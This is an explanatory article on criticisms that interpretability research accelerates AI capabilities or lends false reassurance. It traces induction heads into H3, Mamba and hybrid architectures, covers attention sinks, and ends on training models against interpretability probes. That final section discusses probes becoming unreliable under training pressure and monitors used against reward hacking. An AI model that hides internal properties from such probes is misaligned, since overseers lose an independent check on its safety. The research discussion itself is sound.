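# Does Interpretability Research Speed Up AI Capabilities or Lend False Reassurance? The Criticisms and the Replies

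## What interpretability research is and what critics accuse it of

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models by examining their internal computations. Supporters present much of it as safety work, arguing that people can better control a system they understand. Since about 2022, critics, many of them safety researchers, have objected that the findings help engineers build stronger models, that the results make AI systems look better understood than they are, and that the field takes people and money that other safety work needs more. Defenders answer that the research has done little to advance capabilities (what an AI system can do, and how cheaply and quickly) and that powerful systems are worth understanding for their own sake.

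### Looking inside a model

These models are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. Another step then transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

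A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each text. Nobody writes the procedure that the weights carry out. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and elsewhere.

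A feature is a property that a model's activations represent, such as the text being in French. Many neurons, the single units within a layer, respond to several unrelated things, and a feature often corresponds to a direction across many neurons rather than to one neuron, as researchers once hoped. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network used to separate these directions. It learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a few features in a very long list, and its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at a time. People can label many of the resulting features, for example as "French" or "legal prose". The reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the activations stays unexplained.

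A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a recognisable step. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", OpenAI's small model GPT-2 predicts "Mary" as the next word. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to attention components that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one.

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. A researcher might feed a model a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, record the activations at one layer, and fit a boundary between the two groups. If the boundary also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer contains information correlated with truth. But the model may not use that information. Probes detect correlations rather than causes, which Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem.

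Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. For example, engineers can replace the activations x with x + αv, where v is the direction that represents French and the number α sets the strength of the change. The model may then answer an English question in French.

Most of the quarrel concerns mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the specific parts and algorithms inside a trained network.

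### Capabilities externalities and dual use

A capabilities externality is an advance in capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave an early statement of the idea. It describes a researcher who improves model A's score on a safety metric. The resulting model might have the same general ability as A, or it might also be more capable in general. In the second case, the extra ability is the externality. The paper's example is anomaly detection, the flagging of unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a team could report progress on safety by improving accuracy alone.

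Hendrycks and Mazeika called the overall effect of added capability mixed, because a more able system avoids some accidents but can also do more damage. They advised researchers to measure both safety and capabilities and improve the balance between them. They also drew up a questionnaire for safety papers, which includes a question about how the work could speed up general capabilities.

The claim that an externality is harmful depends on a further premise, either that faster progress leaves less time for safety work to catch up or that stronger AI is more dangerous. Most people who worry about interpretability on these grounds hold some version of this premise. Someone who rejects it can accept every fact about externalities without concluding that they are harmful.

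A result is dual-use if it can be used to make models safer and also to make them more capable. A finding can be dual-use for years without causing any externality, if nobody builds on it. Even if somebody does, its counterfactual contribution (the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it) may be small, because engineers often reach the same design in another way.

### Three things people call safety-washing

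Safety-washing means presenting work or products as making AI safer when they do little or nothing to reduce risk. Scholl (2022) proposed the word to AI alignment researchers in a July post, *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. The post opens with an example of greenwashing, a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain and a lot to advertise. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more resources, more people would misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as helpful to it. The post's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter remembered hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

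Writers have since applied the term to different things, including corporate public relations. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, warned that an AI company could choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, or set up a safety team, feature it in the media and give it little power. She thought the damage would include a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to do the costly work. A reader objected that carbon emissions can be measured, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word might be used to attack anyone with a different opinion. Vaintrob agreed that this was a good point.

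Other writers mean capability research presented as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how easily this could happen. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen standard ability tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. MT-Bench, a conversation test widely used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with the capability score. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model. The method is hard to apply to interpretability because it needs an agreed benchmark, and the field has long been criticized for lacking agreed metrics.

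The remaining use concerns research whose main purpose is to make a field look respectable. Oliver Habryka, who ran an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, wrote in October 2022 that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were acting primarily to "make AI Alignment seem legit". The remark became public in 2023 in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, where a commenter took it to mean actions chosen to shift public discourse and perceptions. Habryka was talking about alignment research in general, and critics of interpretability later borrowed the remark.

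It helps to separate these criticisms because different evidence would settle each one. One can compare a company's publicity with what its tools did, and measure how a technique affects safety and capability. Motives are much harder to establish, and Habryka offered an impression of colleagues, with no count. Other people can also use a sincere study for publicity.

### The charges and the replies

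Some critics argue that interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities because the better engineers understand a model, the more easily they can improve it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, and Shovelain and McKernon (2023), in *The Risk-Reward Tradeoff of Interpretability Research*, have all made this argument. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed to two capability papers that cited work on induction heads (attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it) as a core motivation.

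Shovelain and McKernon lead with a weaker example, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which found a better ratio of model size to training data and led directly to a stronger model. But that finding was about how performance changes with scale, and it didn't require looking inside a network. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) had already excluded scaling laws from research on transparency, its word for interpretability, while allowing that such work may well have capabilities externalities. How strong this criticism looks depends a good deal on what counts as interpretability research.

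Critics who accuse interpretability research of false reassurance say its results persuade developers, regulators or the public that somebody understands a system when nobody does. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika addressed a broader objection, that safety work of any kind would create a false perception of safety and lead to earlier deployment. They did not think this was pressing while many companies had no safety research team, but they wanted the community to guard against it later. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher and teacher, raised the same worry about interpretability.

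Segerie also criticized how talent and money are allocated, complaining that too many newcomers to AI safety choose interpretability over other technical work. A year earlier, Woodside and Hendrycks had given transparency their highest rating for importance but their lowest for both neglectedness and tractability, and had written that the area had set itself goals and not met them. One of those goals was to use transparency tools to find a special function that another person had planted in a network. They also recorded criticisms they did not fully endorse, including that the US defence research agency DARPA had spent several tens of millions of dollars and got nothing solid.

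One of defenders' two main replies is that the dual-use risk is low. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that insights from transparency techniques had not helped researchers improve models, and that the area was having no impact on capabilities research. Even Shovelain and McKernon exempt some of the field. They doubt, for instance, that Neel Nanda's very detailed account of how one small network does modular arithmetic has direct uses in capability work.

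The other reply is that the research has scientific value regardless of its effect on safety. Chris Olah of Anthropic has long defended it partly on grounds of beauty and curiosity. Sharkey and colleagues make the more practical argument that interpretability might extract new knowledge from models. For example, a model that predicts protein structures better than any tool people designed presumably represents something about proteins that people do not yet know.

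The same review states aims for the field that are close to what its critics fear. It defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as "improved network design". It lists better inference and training as aims alongside monitoring models for signs of dangerous behaviour. It also predicts that understanding will build trust and so allow deployment in safety-critical settings. The introduction presents all of these as benefits and does not name faster capabilities or misplaced trust as risks. The review leaves the field's social problems to its final part, which covers policy and social and philosophical questions.

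### Segerie's essay, and a tension in the criticisms

The fullest early statement of the criticisms is Segerie's essay "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", from August 2023. It began as a reply to a list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk, written by Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Segerie's most general objection is that some method that ignores the model's internals would probably do better for nearly any safety purpose on the list. One such purpose is prediction, but researchers usually discover surprising behaviours by testing models from outside and use interpretability to explain them afterwards.

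Another case is the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger. Segerie replies that individual features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a system that plans violence or to one that spots weapons in luggage. The abilities people worry about, such as hacking, are properties of the whole system.

The essay then argues that interpretability may be harmful overall, citing false confidence, safety-washing and dual use. Segerie admits to making some claims too strong in order to start a discussion. The essay still grants that interpretability is good for teaching and for drawing people into AI safety, and that some researchers should continue working on it.

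These accusations are in tension. Interpretability can speed up capabilities only if it produces correct knowledge that engineers can use, but critics who complain of false reassurance and wasted talent assume it produces too little of that knowledge. Woodside and Hendrycks were consistent, since they thought the field had not been useful and therefore had not helped capabilities. Defenders face the reverse problem. If they say the tools are too weak to help capabilities researchers, they must explain why the same tools are strong enough to help with safety.

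A critic can try to make all the charges at once by applying them to different times. Soares, for example, expects that if the field ever succeeds enough to matter strategically, it will stumble on serious capability gains before it saves anyone. This is consistent with the field being nearly useless today, but it makes the capability charge a forecast, which the record so far can neither confirm nor refute.

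Segerie reconciles the two charges differently, arguing that capability is easier to optimise than safety because it has clear metrics. Suppose an interpretability result gives an engineer a rough and partly mistaken idea for a new attention mechanism. The engineer can use some computing time to train a small model, see whether it predicts text better, and drop the idea if it does not. An auditor with an equally rough idea of how a model represents deception has no such test. The auditor's probe may detect nothing because the model is honest, or because the probe is looking for the wrong thing. Half-correct knowledge could therefore speed up capabilities and mislead auditors at the same time. This seems to be the best case for keeping the charges together, and it implies that partial interpretability findings should already have made a real contribution to some model designs.

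## From explaining a model to designing a better one

Critics who say that interpretability has already improved model designs most often cite the induction head. A later example is the attention sink, a token (often the first in a text) that receives much attention even though its content matters little. To judge either case, it helps to know whether the designers used the finding, whether they would have reached the same design without it, and whether the gain lasted in large models. A citation is good evidence that the designers knew of the finding, but weak evidence that they needed it.

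### How an induction head works

In an attention step, each token's vector gives rise to three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to that point. It turns the resulting scores s_ij into weights and uses them to average the values:

output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

This way of turning scores into weights is called the softmax, and it forces the weights to add up to 1. A layer runs several such steps in parallel, and each is called an attention head.

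Suppose each word in "Priya Rao met Tom because Priya" is one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for "Rao" also records that "Priya" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Priya" that matches any key recording "Priya came before". The key at "Rao" matches, so most of the attention weight goes there. The head then copies "Rao" forward, making it a more likely next token. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including names that never appeared in training.

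Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic first described this circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In tiny attention-only transformers, they found induction heads in models with two layers but not in models with one, because an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

The finding drew wide attention when *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made a much larger claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In-context learning here means a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. The team followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared just as in-context learning suddenly improved, and removing them from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.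 The team acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

Later work has strengthened the causal claim for somewhat bigger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that silenced every induction head while models predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter model it fell sharply but stayed above chance, so that model must have had another way to do part of the task.

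### From a circuit to a test

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. Researchers had looked for cheaper replacements for years, and state space models were one family of candidates. Such a model reads tokens in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, the state. In its basic form,

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i and y_i = C x_i

where u_i is the input at step i, x_i is the state and y_i is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B and C, which then stay the same at every step. In 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on text.

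In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) asked whether this gap came from the design or from the effort others had put into tuning transformers. To find out, they used two small artificial tasks that they said were inspired by Olsson and colleagues. In the induction task, a model reads a string of about 30 symbols in which a special marker appears twice, and must output the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and must answer "2".

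The table lists their scores for two-layer models on these tasks alongside the perplexity of 12-layer models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on real text |
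|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event and could not compare tokens at different places in the text. The two tasks that test these abilities do not track language modelling perfectly, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but better on real text. Still, the tasks gave the team a target to design for, and testing a model against it took minutes rather than weeks.

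### How H3 passes the test

H3 is the layer that Fu and colleagues designed to supply the missing abilities. As in attention, it computes a query Q, a key K and a value V from each token. It then combines them as

Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state space layer whose matrix A moves each entry of the state down by one place, so it remembers the last few inputs. SSM_diag is a state space layer whose A has non-zero entries only on the diagonal, and it can hold information for the rest of the text. The two multiplications act as gates, because multiplying by zero blocks a signal.

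In the recall example, suppose one head of the layer handles the key "a". Its K is non-zero only when the current token is "a". The shift layer delays that signal by one step, so it arrives with the next token, "2". The inner multiplication therefore passes "2" and blocks every other value. The diagonal layer stores "2" and keeps outputting it. When "a" appears again at the end, Q becomes non-zero, so the outer multiplication passes the stored "2" as the head's output. The heads for other keys stay at zero. Fu and colleagues wrote out weights for a toy version with four keys and sketched a proof that it solves the task.

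H3 closely resembles the induction circuit. In both, one component attaches each token to the one before it, and another uses that link to look up an answer. The H3 paper also sketches a two-layer attention model for the same task, in which the first layer approximates a shift matrix, and credits the construction to Olsson and colleagues. So the designers clearly used the interpretability finding and didn't just cite it in the introduction.

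H3 is cheaper than attention for a reason that has nothing to do with induction heads. For a text of n tokens, attention has to score about n²/2 pairs. In a state space layer, the output at step i works out as

y_i = f_0 u_i + f_1 u_(i−1) + f_2 u_(i−2) + …, with f_k = C Aᵏ B

The weight f_k depends only on how far back an input lies, not on what the input is, so the sum is a convolution. Computing it term by term would still take about n² steps, but the fast Fourier transform makes it faster. It converts the inputs and the weights into frequencies, where a convolution becomes a single multiplication per frequency, and then converts the result back. Each conversion takes about n log n steps. For 32,768 tokens, n² is about 1.07 billion and n log₂ n is about 490,000, roughly 2,200 times less. The actual reduction is smaller, because the layer also does work that grows in proportion to n and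 because graphics chips run Fourier transforms inefficiently. Fu and colleagues wrote separate software, FlashConv, to reduce that inefficiency.

As the table shows, pure H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer's perplexity at 125 million parameters. A hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6 against 20.6. The team then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a standard text collection, against 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated 1,240 tokens a second after a prompt of 1,536 tokens, 2.4 times as many as a comparable transformer. With a 512-token prompt, it was only about 1.5 times as fast.

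Another result in the paper makes the role of interpretability look smaller. The team also added the same two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, the design that had scored 6.8% on the induction task. This hybrid's perplexity was 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's. The two attention layers could apparently do most of the recall, so it mattered much less whether the other layers could.

Fu and colleagues also probably didn't need the research on induction heads to find their test. They cite a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others for associative recall, and other researchers trace the problem to work on artificial memories from 1969 and 1982. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to take it seriously by giving evidence that this one small skill might account for much of what made transformers good at language.

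### Hyena and Mamba

The next paper, *Hyena Hierarchy*, gave interpretability more credit. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and extended them to longer sequences and larger vocabularies. They used the results to identify three properties of attention worth imitating: its operation depends on the input, it can reach any distance back, and its parameter count does not grow with the length of the text. Hyena alternates gates with long convolutions, whose weights come from a small neural network. H3 is a special case of Hyena with two rounds of gating and convolution.

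Hyena scored 97.2% on associative recall over 131,000 tokens, compared with 0.6% for H3. A Hyena language model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer with about 20% less training computation. Hyena's operator ran 100 times faster than optimised attention on 64,000 tokens, but attention was faster on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens. All the language models in the paper had fewer than a billion parameters.

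Within a year, researchers found that the tests had been too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data, and H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. The team separated out the tokens in real text that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair. These made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size. The old test had one query per sequence, always in the same place, and a small vocabulary, while real text requires many recalls at varying distances. The team wrote a harder version with many queries and showed that adding input-dependent operations, such as a little attention on repeated word pairs, closed up to 97.4% of the gap.

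Arora and colleagues cited the induction-head papers, but they found the fault by comparing predictions on different kinds of token, a black-box method that needs no access to a network's internals. Their diagnosis was more accurate than the earlier one.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, reached a similar conclusion about input dependence at the same time. In S4, H3 and Hyena, the layer that moves information along the sequence treats every token alike. Mamba computes some of its state space parameters afresh from each token. In the simplest case this amounts to

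h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where h is the state, x is the input and g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. If the token is a filler such as "um", g can be near 0 and the state stays as it was. If a new document begins, g can be near 1 and the old state disappears. The weights then depend on content as well as distance, so the Fourier shortcut no longer works. Gu and Dao replaced it with an algorithm that updates the state in fast on-chip memory and whose cost grows in proportion to n.

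Gu and Dao used two artificial tasks to motivate Mamba's design. They described the first, the induction task, as coming from mechanistic interpretability and as "surprisingly predictive" of in-context learning. After training on 256-token sequences, Mamba solved the task on sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length. The second task, selective copying, requires a model to reproduce some tokens and skip irrelevant ones scattered between them. The H3 design reached 57.0% accuracy and Mamba reached 99.8%, so Gu and Dao concluded that H3-style gates were not enough.

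Mamba was the first design without attention to match a strong transformer recipe at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters. It also generated text five times faster. The 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters.

Most of this would probably have happened without induction heads. Selective copying has no connection with interpretability and appeared in a 2019 paper under another name. Gates that depend on the input had been standard in recurrent networks since the 1990s, and Gu and Dao present their mechanism as a generalisation of them. The papers are also less independent than they look. Dao co-wrote H3, Hyena and Mamba, and most of the *Zoology* team worked in the same Stanford group as the H3 team, so a habit of testing on recall could easily have spread between projects, whatever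 its origin.

### The hybrids of 2025 and 2026

A state of fixed size can't hold an unlimited amount of text, so a pure Mamba model eventually fails to repeat a long passage that a transformer could copy. Designers have mostly responded by combining the two kinds of layer in one model. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes how frontier models have recently used linear attention, the family of layers whose computation grows in proportion to n. Some designers put a few ordinary attention layers between the linear ones, and others use attention restricted to a window of recent tokens.

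The mixture is now common among open models. Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 36 linear layers and 12 full attention layers, according to *CRANE* (2026). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that Alibaba later used the same design for its Qwen3.5 family. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has the same three-to-one ratio, which its developers found to be the best trade-off between efficiency and accuracy. Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines attention with Mamba layers.

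The linear layers in Qwen3-Next are of a type called Gated DeltaNet, which its designers presented as an improvement on Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. Kimi Linear uses a refinement, Kimi Delta Attention. Both store associations between keys and values in a matrix S, and update it roughly as

S_t = S_(t−1) + β (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The layer first looks up the value S already holds for the new key, then adds only the difference between the new value and that one, scaled by β. Suppose a text first pairs "capital" with "Bonn" and later with "Berlin". Plain addition would leave a blend of the two, but this rule replaces "Bonn" with "Berlin". The actual layers also let old entries fade.

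This turns associative recall into an update rule, but the rule comes mostly from outside interpretability. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the delta rule in 1960. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber put it into linear attention early in 2021, some months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads. H3 mainly contributed the practice of testing for recall. Moonshot's report on Kimi Linear includes the many-query recall task from *Zoology* among its small artificial tests.

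Engineers give practical reasons for using hybrids. Full attention stores a key and a value for every token it has read, so its cache grows with the text. *KVBuffer* (2026) explains that hybrids keep some softmax attention because it retrieves well and use linear layers to save memory and generation time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives the cache as the reason for another three-to-one hybrid. The team chose Kimi Delta Attention over Gated DeltaNet after trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which the switch raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes the same kind of comparison at 31.6 billion parameters, in which only the linear layer changed. Designers at this stage are comparing benchmark scores and do not need a theory of why one layer scores higher.

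Hybrids do not suit every purpose. The Mellum 2 team, building a model for code editors, found every hybrid they tried clearly slower than pure attention on short inputs. They blamed immature software and expected the difference to shrink, but kept attention for now.

Interpretability researchers have also studied these models after engineers had built and released them. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrids, the softmax layers carry out the retrieval, while the linear layers help construct the query, which determines what the softmax layers retrieve. This may explain why the quality of the linear layers still matters even when softmax attention handles the recall.

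### Attention sinks

Attention sinks have a shorter path from finding to product. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, mostly at MIT and Meta, named them in September 2023 in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to handle endless conversations without a growing cache. The obvious method is to cache only the most recent tokens, but models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Meta's Llama 2 13B rose to 5,158.

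The team found that many heads gave a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. They attributed this to the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first one, so the model learns to put the spare weight there. If the first token leaves the cache, that weight shifts to tokens that do matter. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

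The resulting method, StreamingLLM, needs no retraining. It kept models stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at each step. The model still loses anything outside the window, so its memory is no longer than before. Xiao and colleagues also trained small models with a dedicated sink token at the start, and found that this one token could replace the four.

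Later designers changed attention so that it no longer needed a dump. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 with up to 117 billion parameters, add a learned number b for each head to the denominator of the softmax:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to almost nothing. OpenAI's model card compares this design to attention sinks and to "off-by-one" attention, which the programmer Evan Miller proposed in a July 2023 blog post. Miller's version fixes the extra term at 1.

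Alibaba's Qwen team took a different approach in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They multiplied each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the model can shut off a head's output regardless of where the head attends. With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion parameters. The team used the gate in the full attention layers of Qwen3-Next, whose other layers use Gated DeltaNet.

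The evidence that designers used the finding is strong for StreamingLLM, good for gpt-oss, and weaker for gated attention. The Qwen team compared about 30 places and ways to add a gate, picked the one that performed best, and credited the gain mainly to extra non-linearity and to gates that are mostly closed. They seem to have tried the design for other reasons and found afterward that it removed the attention sinks.

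The gains have lasted so far, since both changes went into large released models. It is harder to say whether they would have happened anyway. In June 2023, three months before Xiao and colleagues, Yelysei Bondarenko and two colleagues at Qualcomm had traced a problem in compressing models to attention heads that were learning to do nothing. To store activations with fewer bits, they too proposed a gate on attention, along with a modified softmax. So engineers were reaching these designs while working on at least two practical problems, and neither required the AI safety community.

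However, both groups made progress by looking at what attention heads were doing. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts such free-form analysis as interpretability and lists it among the field's successes. By that definition, and by the one used here, interpretability contributed a good deal to current attention layers. But critics can't cite this as evidence that safety-motivated mechanistic interpretability speeds up AI, because hardly any of the work was of that kind.

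### Wache, Chan and what the hybrids change

Soon after H3 appeared, some AI safety researchers on Twitter described the paper as a capability advance caused by interpretability. Their concern helped to prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post on whether to publish such work. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), Magdalena Wache wrote that, as far as she knew, the worry that interpretability would advance capabilities had been mostly theoretical until then, and that this was a real example. She pointed out that the new architectures needed less computation to process long texts, and that both the H3 and Hyena papers acknowledged the influence of the induction-head paper. She did not think these two papers would bring advanced AI much closer, and thought it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. She was worried because understanding models could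 evidently lead to capability advances.

Chan replied that authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that to his knowledge none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up as models grew. He appealed to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computation tend to overtake methods with human insight built in. The thread's short list of exceptions included attention, residual connections (the practice of adding each step's result to its input) and better ways of encoding a token's position. Chan also granted that because successes are rare, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and that a single success could have a very large effect.

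Others have objected to this way of measuring interpretability's effect on capabilities. In a later discussion of the same question, one participant argued that Chris Olah's work had shaped how many people picture neural networks, and had probably improved many capability decisions that no paper records. The participant compared it to a well-loved linear algebra textbook, which surely helps machine learning research although nobody could name a result it produced. A sceptic answered that such influence is very hard to attribute, and that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere.

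The objection is right that citations miss this kind of influence, but they can also exaggerate it, because authors like to connect a design to a well-known finding after trying many things that did not work. H3 is a useful check because the paper records the influence and describes its experiments in detail. Even there, the induction-head work seems to have supplied only a reason to trust an old test and a sketch of a solution. Less visible influence could have been larger elsewhere, but anyone who claims this needs at least one engineer's account of a decision that it changed.

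Chan's view shifted in 2024, after he read the Mamba paper. He called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities. His earlier claim that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models now felt substantially weaker to him. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because researchers had long studied models on toy tasks and Gu and Dao had not used Olsson and colleagues' measurements.

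The hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 show that Chan's 2023 verdict was wrong about scale. Relatives of H3 and Mamba now make up three quarters of the sequence layers in some large models that companies have released, and Wache's forecast about the architecture also looks too cautious. It is unclear whether the same is true of the strongest models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish their layer designs. Mamba's designers found H3's gates insufficient, and the layers now in use work differently from H3's.

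The part of the verdict about credit is much better supported. The delta rule, input-dependent gates and associative recall all existed before anyone had described an induction head, and several groups had strong commercial reasons to reduce the cost of processing long texts. The discovery of induction heads probably led a small group of researchers to concentrate on recall somewhat earlier than they otherwise would have. That is a capabilities externality, though likely a small one, and no published evidence measures how much time it saved.

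## Using interpretability tools inside training

The engineers who built H3 and its successors read about a circuit and then designed a layer themselves. Interpretability tools can also affect capabilities more directly, when developers use them during training to help determine what a model learns. Safety researchers had already tried several versions of this by February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it wanted to rebuild model training around the idea. Other people in AI safety objected that this would ruin one of the few independent checks on a model's safety.

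### Three ways to train on internals

Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what its developers want. After each batch of examples, software computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights to lower the loss fastest, and moves them a small step that way.

The most direct method adds a probe's score to the loss:

L = L_task + λ p(a)

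Here a stands for the model's activations, p(a) is the probe's estimate that some unwanted property is present, and λ sets how heavily that estimate counts. The gradient passes through the probe, so it shows precisely how to change each weight to lower p(a). Nobody has to judge each answer, and in principle the method could reduce anything a probe can detect, even a property that leaves no trace in the text. Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable, but careful design reduces the risk, as Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

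Reinforcement learning uses the probe less directly. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the rule includes a probe, the reward for an answer y might be

R(y) = R_task(y) − λ p(y)

The gradient no longer passes through the probe, and training uses only one number per answer. This method suits qualities that take a lot of work to check. A program can test whether code runs, but finding the errors in a long biography requires a person or a strong model with web search. A probe can give a rough estimate of accuracy with almost no extra computation.

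Engineers can also alter the activations themselves during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. To remove a concept, they subtract the part of each activation vector x that lies along the concept's direction v, where v has length 1:

x′ = x − (x · v) v

The model then has to learn the task without using that concept. This could stop it from picking up an accidental association in the examples.

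Or they can add the unwanted concept while the model trains and stop adding it afterwards. It sounds backwards to push a model toward flattery in order to keep it from becoming a flatterer. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain why it can work with a standard result about training on rewards:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the probability after ideal training. The reward is r, and β limits how far training can move the model. Suppose the examples reward flattery just enough to double its odds. Ordinary training would change the weights until the odds had doubled. If a steering vector has already doubled them, the weights don't need to change, and the odds drop back when engineers remove the vector. A temporary instruction to flatter the user can have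 the same effect.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist Tom McGrath, proposes using interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each example. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what an update would teach the model before they apply it.

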